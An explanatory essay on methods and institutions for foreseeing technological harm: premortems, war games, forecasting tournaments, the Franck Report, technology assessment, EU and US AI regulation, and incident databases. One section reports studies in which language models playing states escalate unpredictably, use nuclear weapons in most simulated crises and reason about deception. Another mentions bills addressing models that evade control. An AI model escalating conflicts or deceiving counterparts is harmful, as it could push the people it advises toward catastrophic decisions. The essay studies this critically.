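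The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem to make dissent easier. A team imagines that its project has failed, and each member suggests reasons why. In a premortem on software for planning air campaigns, a man who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. If an infant formula company had imagined that its product had caused thousands of deaths, a saleswoman who had seen the village wells might have warned that mothers would mix the formula with contaminated water.

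A 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who imagined an event had already happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it. The paper did not assess how good the reasons were, as the economist Jason Collins notes in *The premortem*. Klein misreported this result when he wrote that the exercise improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and others who recommend premortems often repeat the figure. A team that would have listed ten reasons might list thirteen and still miss the real cause of a later failure.

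The same paper also casts doubt on the usual explanation, "prospective hindsight", which attributes the benefit to looking back from an imagined future. Treating the outcome as certain mattered more. People who did so gave longer explanations with more specific episodes, whether the event lay in the past or the future.

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff provided better evidence in 2016, in an experiment that Collins summarises. They randomly divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into small teams. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to put a new fuse on a torpedo, which was based on a real project that had run into serious, unexpected problems. Senior academics rated the results without knowing which technique each team had used. Teams that did a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and were more likely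 to find the unexpected problems from the real project.

Premortems also reduce overconfidence. In an experiment with 178 students, imagining that a plan for a flu lockdown had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop among students judging a plan to deal with a security breach. In a second test with 43 students, groups did no better than individuals, but a test that small could easily miss a difference.

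There is less evidence that people then change what they do. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi et al., 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people did tasks such as predicting basketball results or setting health goals. Imagining failure made them less overconfident but also more inclined to blame bad luck and other things beyond their control. It did not affect whether they acted to improve their results. The participants worked alone, so the studies do not test the benefit Klein cares about most, that quiet colleagues speak up.

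Teams may find the problem and keep the plan anyway. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams through a year-long project to make a video game. On average, a team thought of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complex, for instance because it had too many levels, yet few teams simplified their game. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, gave a more favourable assessment. Its reviewers looked at 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and recommended the technique as a good way to find risks. But EFCOG's own members used the technique, and it is easier to show that premortems find risks than that they prevent them.

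### A nuclear war game in 1983

In a war game, organisers set up a crisis and give each team a role. The teams decide what to do, umpires judge the consequences, and the teams respond to them. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped develop such games, remarked that nobody can draw up a list of the things that would never occur to them. An opponent who is trying to win can think of some of those things.

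Schelling also suggested the idea behind Proud Prophet, a secret US game about a war between NATO and the Soviet Union. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's online journal War Room, reconstructs the game. It began on 13 June 1983 and ran around the clock for 12 days, with several hundred people taking part. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the most senior US officer, made the final decisions for the American side, but stand-ins spoke for them so that the other players would not know they were involved.

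The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to work out who was responsible. The Soviets and their allies then invaded, and used chemical weapons on NATO's air bases. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited strike with low-yield nuclear shells. The Soviet team replied in kind, although American planners had assumed that such a strike would persuade the Soviets to stop. Both sides moved on to larger weapons, against ports and bridges and then military bases near cities. Each side explained its intentions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger then ordered a massive nuclear attack, the last stage in NATO doctrine, and the umpires counted half a billion dead.

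Neither side had wanted a nuclear war, and the American players had followed their existing strategy step by step, so the game is a simulated example of structural risk.

Proud Prophet was unusual because its players included people who could change the strategy. Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, wrote that Weinberger and Vessey abandoned several strategic ideas immediately afterwards, including early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning. This is difficult to verify because the official report is heavily redacted, and most of what is publicly known comes from Bracken and from Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and spoke for Weinberger in it. The United States also kept the option of launching before enemy warheads land, whatever Weinberger concluded.

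The Soviet team consisted of American officials and intelligence analysts, who used Soviet war plans as US experts understood them. Their massive response therefore shows what informed Americans expected the Soviets to do. A single game also can't show how often a limited strike would lead to a general war. War Room reports similar outcomes in games in 2004 and 2018, but the political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified US games from the Cold War and found that the American officials playing them were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

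Other exercises follow a script. In November 1983 NATO ran Able Archer 83 to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In its scenario, published by the National Security Archive, a limited nuclear attack again fails to stop the enemy and wider use follows. The script fixed this outcome in advance, so the exercise is not evidence of what commanders would choose. Some historians think Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, which would have made war briefly more likely, though others believe the danger has been exaggerated.

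### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about competition to build powerful AI. Teams of players represent AI companies and governments, mainly those of the United States and China. Each round covers a year or more of simulated time. Teams choose policies and research priorities, and may negotiate with or spy on one another. Facilitators decide the outcomes, partly by rolling dice, and announce new technologies as teams develop them.

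A game session in Paris brought together 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China within the first hour, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Races between teams tended to make the simulated world less stable. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between rivals who had strong reasons to compete. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them in force. Companies' interests often clashed with those of their governments, stolen technology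 could change who was ahead, and an unexpected crisis could change the direction of a game.

The players had no script, so their frequent agreements suggest that people who understand the incentives to race may still look for a way out. Other patterns follow more closely from the rules. When a facilitator decides that a chip ban makes an invasion more likely, that decision reflects the facilitator's beliefs about Taiwan. The findings also came from three lead facilitators, although an independent interviewer questioned them using a structured procedure. Forty-three games under the same assumptions are therefore much weaker evidence than 43 separate historical cases would be.

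The game is better suited to teaching people how their decisions affect one another. An official who has seen an agreement fail in play because nobody could verify compliance may take verification more seriously afterwards. Testing this would mean following players for years and comparing them with similar officials who had not played.

### Language models that play states

Games with senior officials are expensive and hard to repeat, so researchers have begun to use language models as players. In November 2025 George Mason University's National Security Institute had NATO defence attachés play through an Arctic crisis against an AI-powered adversary. According to the institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the aim was to find out whether an off-the-shelf system with a little extra prompting and preparation could imitate a state believably, not to judge the attachés' decisions.

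Language models often escalate when they play every side in a simulation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight copies of a model each ran a fictional country for two simulated weeks. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes in scenarios that began without a conflict. They tended to build up arms and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

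Newer models have not been more restrained. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, simulated 21 nuclear crises between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the crises, and no model surrendered. The models reasoned at length about deception and what their opponent believed.

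That 95 percent is not a forecast of what presidents would do. Real leaders have held back through several severe crises, and Pauly's officials did so even when nothing real was at stake. Models are also trained partly on novels, histories and strategy papers, which give more space to crises that escalated than to ones that died down. The rules of the game also affect the result, because a player who must choose from a menu of moves cannot ask for another week to think.

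In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than 100 national security experts and to language models. The experts and the models largely agreed on broad strategy but differed considerably in the specific actions they chose. When a model simulated a team's discussion, the members agreed with one another far too readily. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its decisions. A simulation with this flaw cannot show how much the outcome depends on who is in charge, which may have mattered a good deal in the false alarms of the Cold War.

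The experiments are more informative about the models themselves. If an army used a model to suggest responses in a crisis, the model's tendency to escalate could influence real decisions. The developers of such a tool should test it in crisis games, ideally with the officers who would read its advice.

### Delphi surveys and the Brier score

Forecasting starts from a question with a clear answer, such as whether an event will happen by a given date. A Delphi survey collects experts' estimates without letting the most senior or most talkative person dominate. The organisers question each expert separately, circulate the answers and reasons anonymously, and ask everyone to reconsider. They repeat this until the answers settle.

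Researchers at RAND, a US military research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In an early trial, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by three-quarters. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the end of five rounds they ranged from 167 to 360, after the researchers made some adjustments. The experts came much nearer to agreeing, but their estimates were never tested, so the trial couldn't show whether they had become more accurate. Later experiments, using questions whose answers could be checked, suggest that Delphi groups usually do better than ordinary meetings and somewhat better than the average of the first answers.

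A scoring rule measures accuracy once the answer is known. The most common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible forecast scores 1. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that a regulator will recall a product this year. If the recall happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

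| Forecast | Score if recalled | Score if not recalled | Average score if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

On average, forecasters get the best score by stating the probability they really believe. Exaggerating their confidence lowers their expected score, just as saying 50 percent to avoid committing themselves does.

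The scoring rule works much less well for rare disasters. If each of many events has a 1 percent chance, a forecaster who always says zero will score better on 99 questions out of 100 than one who correctly says 1 percent. Over many questions the accurate forecaster wins, with an average score of 0.0099 against 0.0100 (lower is better), but it would take thousands of questions to tell the two apart with any confidence. A forecast of human extinction could not be scored at all if it came true, because no one would be left to score it.

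### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament on the largest risks to humanity, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. The participants were 80 experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting shorter-term political and economic questions. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally in mixed teams. They could win prizes for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

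The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of a disaster by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in each subject.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
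| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. The experts knew more about the subject, but people who already worry about a danger are more likely to spend a career on it. The superforecasters had better forecasting records, but on questions that resolved within a year or two. Both groups put the risk of extinction well below Toby Ord's one in six for existential catastrophe, which is a broader category.

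By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term questions could be checked. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute found that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. Across four questions about AI performance, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Three of the questions were about standard tests. The fourth was about a gold medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better and a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

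The experts' record on AI progress is not evidence that they are also right about extinction. Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and people who made better short-term forecasts did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk. AI can also improve quickly without causing deaths. But superforecasters who considered AI safe mainly because they expected it to develop slowly have lost their main reason for that view.

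### AI forecasters and shifting timelines

AI systems have since become good forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question on the site's own scale. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

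Bots are far cheaper than professionals, so a ministry could update thousands of forecasts every day. This would help with dangers that somebody has already turned into a question. A forecaster asked in 1965 whether sales of infant formula would double in Africa might have answered well without considering the well water used to mix it. The questions in the comparison also covered only a few months, so good scores on them don't establish that bots can foresee a technology's social effects over decades.

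In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply brought forward its forecasts for AI progress. All the forecasters involved now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only a 50 percent chance of its arriving before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

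Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something important, so a large revision is not by itself a sign of bad forecasting. The group said its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That is a narrow basis for so large a change, since one laboratory may not represent the others. The revision also shows how uncertain the earlier dates were. A government that had planned in October for 2029 or later would have lost much of its preparation time within a month. It would have done better to prepare for a range of dates from the start, beginning with the measures that take longest.

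The exception for a deliberate slowdown also matters, because if governments read the forecast and slowed AI down, the predicted systems would not arrive on time and the forecast might look like a false alarm. A record of hits and misses is therefore a poor measure of a warning's usefulness. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by giving one probability if governments act and another if they don't, though events will test only one of them.

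### The Franck Report

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic bomb test, seven scientists at the University of Chicago finished a secret report on what the bomb would do to world politics. James Franck, a Nobel-winning physicist, chaired the committee, which included Leo Szilard. They argued that the United States could not rely on secrecy, because the basic science was widely known, or on controlling the world's uranium. They warned that if it used the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would stop trusting it, and a nuclear arms race would be "on in earnest not later than the morning after our first demonstration". They thought other countries might catch up with the United States in three or four years.

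The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after Hiroshima, and the arms race that followed lasted for decades. The committee had forecast the arms race accurately without a game, a survey or a scoring rule. Its members understood the physics and thought carefully about how a suspicious government would react to a rival's new weapon.

The Franck Report recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries, as a first step towards international control. Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but did not get to see him. He left it with a covering note by the physicist Arthur Compton, who pointed out that it did not consider the lives an early end to the war might save. Historians aren't sure that Stimson read the report. A few days later, four leading scientists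 advising the government, including Compton, wrote that they could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

The committee's remedy might have failed even if Stimson had adopted it. A demonstration bomb could have been a dud, or Japan's leaders might have watched it explode and fought on. Soviet scientists had been working on a bomb since 1943, with help from spies inside the American project, and Stalin might have pressed ahead whatever happened to Japan. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but it could not agree on terms with the Soviet Union.

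But the government never seriously weighed the arms race against the benefits of using the bomb. Officials wanted to end a war that was killing thousands of people every week, and the report was about the decades after it. Secrecy also kept the scientists from taking their case to the public or to Congress.

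## Public institutions for noticing social harm early

When James Franck took his committee's report to Washington in 1945, no public body there had the job of studying what a new technology might do to society. Several governments have since set up institutions to do this. They all face the problem that a harm is usually easiest to prevent before anyone knows about it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

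Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control. In the early 1900s, for example, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads. By the time smog and traffic deaths were obvious, people had arranged their homes, shops and jobs around driving.

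More research at the start helps only up to a point. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that an early technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only once people have built it into products and used them on a large scale. Sometimes, though, people know of a risk early and still don't act on it. Experts warned about leaded petrol when it would have been fairly cheap to give up, but it stayed in use, and by the 1970s refineries and millions of engines depended on it.

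Collingridge proposed keeping decisions easy to correct instead of relying on prediction. A decision is easy to correct if mistakes show up quickly and can be undone with little loss. This favours small projects, short construction times, and keeping alternatives available.

Flexibility usually costs something. Suppose a health service wants an AI system for its telephone advice line. A ten-year contract costs £80 million, which the service must pay even if it stops using the system. A contract it can cancel each year costs £10 million a year. If p is the chance that the service discovers a serious problem after one year and cancels, the expected cost of the flexible contract in millions of pounds is:

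10p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 90p

This is less than 80 when p is above about 22 percent. At lower values the flexible contract costs more on average. It may still be worth having, because managers who have already paid for ten years will be tempted to keep a bad system running.

The strategy fails when harm appears late, as it did with CFCs. If the problem with the advice line takes 15 years to emerge, the health service pays an extra £20 million for a right to cancel that it never has reason to use. The strategy also fails when the first mistake is irreversible, as with a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory or an AI model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Competition also makes the strategy hard to follow, because a company that stays small and cautious may lose its market to one that doesn't.

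### The Office of Technology Assessment

The United States created the first national body of this kind, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 1972 act set it up to give Congress early indications of the probable benefits and harms of new technologies. It opened in 1974 and produced about 750 publications in just over two decades.

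The chair of a congressional committee could request a study from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), as could OTA's director or its board, which had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Staff then assembled a panel of outside experts and representatives of affected groups to advise them. The report normally set out several policies and their likely consequences without recommending one, which helped OTA stay on good terms with both parties.

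OTA was meant to warn of harms early and to give Congress technical advice independent of the president's agencies. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, considers the advice the more important reason for its creation. The two purposes did not fit together easily, because a committee drafting a bill wants help with that bill and has little reason to commission a study of a harm nobody has noticed. Since Congress tightly controlled OTA's tasks, early warning was likely to come second.

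In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. OTA's *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984), by the physicist Ashton Carter, concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to guide public expectations or national policy. Defence officials wanted OTA to withdraw the paper, but it refused. Four decades later, no country can stop a large nuclear attack, and the American interceptors in Alaska and California are meant to stop a small one.

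Carter made a correct and politically inconvenient forecast that a technology would not work, but this was mainly a question of physics and engineering. Foreseeing what people will do with a technology that does work is harder, and one good forecast out of about 750 publications cannot show how often OTA managed it.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. Republicans had won both houses the previous November after promising to shrink government, and *Fact Sheet* (Graves and Schuman, 2019) attributes the decision to that pledge. OTA cost only about $22 million a year. Opponents said it duplicated the work of other agencies, a worry members of Congress had also raised when it was proposed. Some also complained that its studies took too long to be useful in drafting laws. The act that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by giving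 it a budget.

The closure is poor evidence about the quality of OTA's work. It is better evidence of how exposed an advisory body is when its funding depends on the politicians it advises. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, former assistant director Peter Blair recalled that observers had expected from the start that such an agency could not survive in a highly partisan environment. By his count, OTA lasted 23 years.

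### Bringing users into the design

OTA wrote for legislators, who usually consider a technology after its designers have finished. Dutch researchers developed constructive technology assessment in the 1980s to influence the design itself. The organisers of an assessment identify who will make, use, regulate or suffer from a technology, and write scenarios of how these people might respond to it and to one another. They then bring designers together with some of the people affected, while the design or the plans for introducing the technology can still change. Ideally they repeat the process as the technology develops.

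Retèl and colleagues (2009) applied the method to a new breast cancer test in *Constructive technology assessment (CTA) as a tool in coverage with evidence development*. The test measures the activity of 70 genes in a tumour to help doctors and patients decide on further treatment. The researchers surveyed staff at 15 Dutch hospitals before and after the test arrived, and sent questionnaires to patients. Hospitals took a median of 1.2 months to start using the test. Among the 77 patients who replied, those the test rated as high risk felt worse about their results, including those rated as low risk by the usual clinical criteria. Doctors disputed the test's validity, a possibility raised in a 2004 scenario before the test came into use.

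A laboratory check of the test could not have found any of this. The researchers measured the effects of the test, but they had no comparison group of hospitals that introduced it without an assessment, so it is unclear whether the assessment itself made patients better off.

Anticipatory governance, an American approach that developed around nanotechnology in the 2000s, combines foresight, public discussion, and social scientists working inside laboratories. A social scientist might regularly ask an engineer why she chose one material over another and who would have to dispose of it. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling connect such concerns about public engagement and accountability with Collingridge's older work.

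Both approaches depend on who takes part. A workshop on infant formula with doctors and mothers from Geneva would have missed the danger of mixing formula with contaminated well water. Even a well-chosen group of 30 people cannot show what happens when millions use a product at once, so these methods are better at finding problems in how one hospital or family uses a product than at finding a flash crash.

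### European rules for models and platforms

The European Union regulates the largest AI models and the largest online platforms under separate laws, and only the platform law starts from effects on society.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet those duties. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

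The Act narrows that last category, which sounds broad enough to cover almost any interaction failure, by defining systemic risk as risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and the developer does the assessment. A developer can test whether its model helps a novice make a virus, but it has no comparable test for what happens when thousands of employers use the model to screen the same applicants. The code requires developers to keep collecting and analysing data after release but, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), it does not specify how to analyse them.

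The Digital Services Act requires companies whose platforms or search engines have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, how the design and use of these services affect matters such as elections, fundamental rights, the protection of children and people's mental wellbeing. They must also do this before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. They have to reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit, and qualified researchers can ask for access to their data. These duties apply to a chatbot only if it counts as a platform or search engine and has enough users.

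The duty to assess a feature before launch has had at least one clear effect. In April 2024 TikTok introduced an app in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for watching videos. Within weeks, the European Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not submitted a risk assessment beforehand. The Commission was concerned that the rewards could be addictive, especially for children, not that the software was faulty. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August promised not to bring them back in the EU. Nobody will know how much harm this prevented, because the programme ended before anyone could measure it.

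### Three proposals before Congress

The United States has no federal law of either kind. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Status | Who checks the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version from Representative Lori Trahan; the original dates from July | Independent verification organisations, without binding federal safety standards |
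| MONITOR Act | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations, with government approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House | Government evaluators working inside AI companies |

None of the three bills is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

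The proposals mainly assess models and the companies that build them. The July version of FRONTIER defined catastrophic risk in a way that excluded slower harms. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the risk had to be of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, "in a single incident", and the model had to have done one of a few things, such as helping with a weapon or evading control. The deaths from infant formula happened one at a time in separate homes. A similar pattern of harm from AI would not meet this definition, however many people died.

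The July bill's single-incident wording was a choice. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that state laws also specify a single incident, but an earlier federal draft did not. The bill left states free to regulate how people use AI and to protect children, so its sponsors may have expected other laws to deal with everyday harms. This is a reasonable division of labour if those laws exist and somebody enforces them.

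The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with a structural risk. It would let the regulator limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. A ban would bind every American developer, so no company would fall behind a domestic rival by keeping people in charge. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, when the AI Futures Project expects AI to already be able to replace the best human researchers.

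### What incident databases miss

Rules written in advance cannot cover every harm, so regulators also need to find out what is going wrong. Aviation authorities have done this for decades by collecting reports of accidents and near misses. For AI, the main public collections of incident reports are the AI Incident Database, the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), and AIAAIC, which is smaller and independent. They gather most of their cases from news reports.

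*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used all three to study 1,331 incidents involving children. Harm occurred more often alongside misuse, or failures in governance or in the setting where people used the system, than alongside defects in the model. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The detector's error was ordinary, but it became serious because nobody checked the image before the police confronted him.

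This is some of the most direct evidence that testing models alone misses much of the harm from AI, but it is provisional. Jiao and colleagues' coders agreed only moderately about what had failed. Journalists can also interview a headmaster or police chief much more easily than they can inspect a model, so institutional failures may look more common than they are.

News coverage distorts the record in other ways. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that the databases favour large, English-speaking companies. Mengesha and colleagues add that the databases favour sudden, dramatic events over slow and widespread ones. A false arrest is news the day it happens, while a worker's gradual loss of a skill, or residents' gradual loss of influence over their town council, may never be recorded.

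Nor does a rising count show that a technology is becoming more dangerous, because people may simply be using it more. Mengesha and colleagues borrow a method from epidemiology to separate the two:

growth in harm per use = (growth in harm) ÷ (growth in use)

If reports of harm triple while use quadruples, reported harm per use has fallen by a quarter. If journalists have also become twice as likely to report each case, actual harm has grown by only half, and harm per use has fallen by more than 60 percent.

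A search of the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some entries describe many conversations, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. One of the 2025 entries drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users, so a single company disclosure can change the estimate more than a year of news reports.

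Epidemiologists can also estimate how many cases nobody recorded. Suppose one database has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 appear in both. If the two are compiled independently, the first contains 60 of the second's 150 incidents, or 40 percent, so it presumably contains 40 percent of all incidents. The total would be about 500, of which 210 are in neither database. But databases that draw on the same newspapers share more cases than chance would produce, which makes the estimate too low.

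Mandatory reports could fill some of the gaps, but the existing duties are narrow. The EU requires reports of serious incidents, but its definition leaves out many harms, and it has no mandate to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only a few developers and only extreme events. Even where reporting is long established, most cases go unreported. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found a median underreporting rate of 94 percent for adverse drug reactions.

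*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases lack the activity logs and system details an investigator would need to find the cause of an incident. Developers and the businesses that use their systems hold this information, and they may have reason to keep it private.

### Delay, capture and paperwork

Assessment can do harm by keeping useful technology from people who need it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the US government's concern that overregulation would slow AI development. The best figures come from medicine. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, which sped up approvals. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe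 caused the loss of at most 56,000.

Delay can lead to many deaths, but in this case much of the delay came from a shortage of staff, and the government reduced it without abolishing the reviews. The same could be true of AI. In discussing a framework proposed by OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a requirement to test models before release is effective only if the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. Because there are only about five leading developers, it thinks government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

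Fees from industry, however, give a regulator a reason to please the companies that pay them. This can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the businesses it oversees. Companies can also try to influence rules before they become law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company said it would revise the draft after safety advocates criticized it. Publicity had some effect in this case, but only because someone leaked the draft.

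A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to make auditors more honest. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

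The July version of FRONTIER required the largest developers to hire their own verifiers, as the Gujarat factories had done. As some protection, the government would license the verifiers, and congressional auditors would report each year on their independence. The Gujarat experiment suggests it would be safer to assign verifiers at random and pay them from a common fund. But judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, and a spot check works only if the second inspector can determine the right answer.

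Assessments can also become documents that nobody uses. In the United States, federal agencies must write an environmental impact statement before approving a major project that could significantly affect the environment. Between 2010 and 2018, these statements took four and a half years on average, and a typical final statement was more than 600 pages long. When platforms published their first risk reports under the Digital Services Act in late 2024, a coalition of civil society groups complained that the reports focused on what users post, paid too little attention to the platforms' design, and included little evidence that the remedies worked. Managers can also ignore a correct assessment, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank.

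A regulator can ask a company for a numerical forecast, less than a page long, that will later turn out right or wrong. For example, a platform that says a new feature will not keep children up at night could state in advance how much night-time use it expects, and agree to withdraw the feature if use exceeds that level. Researchers with access to the data could then check the result.
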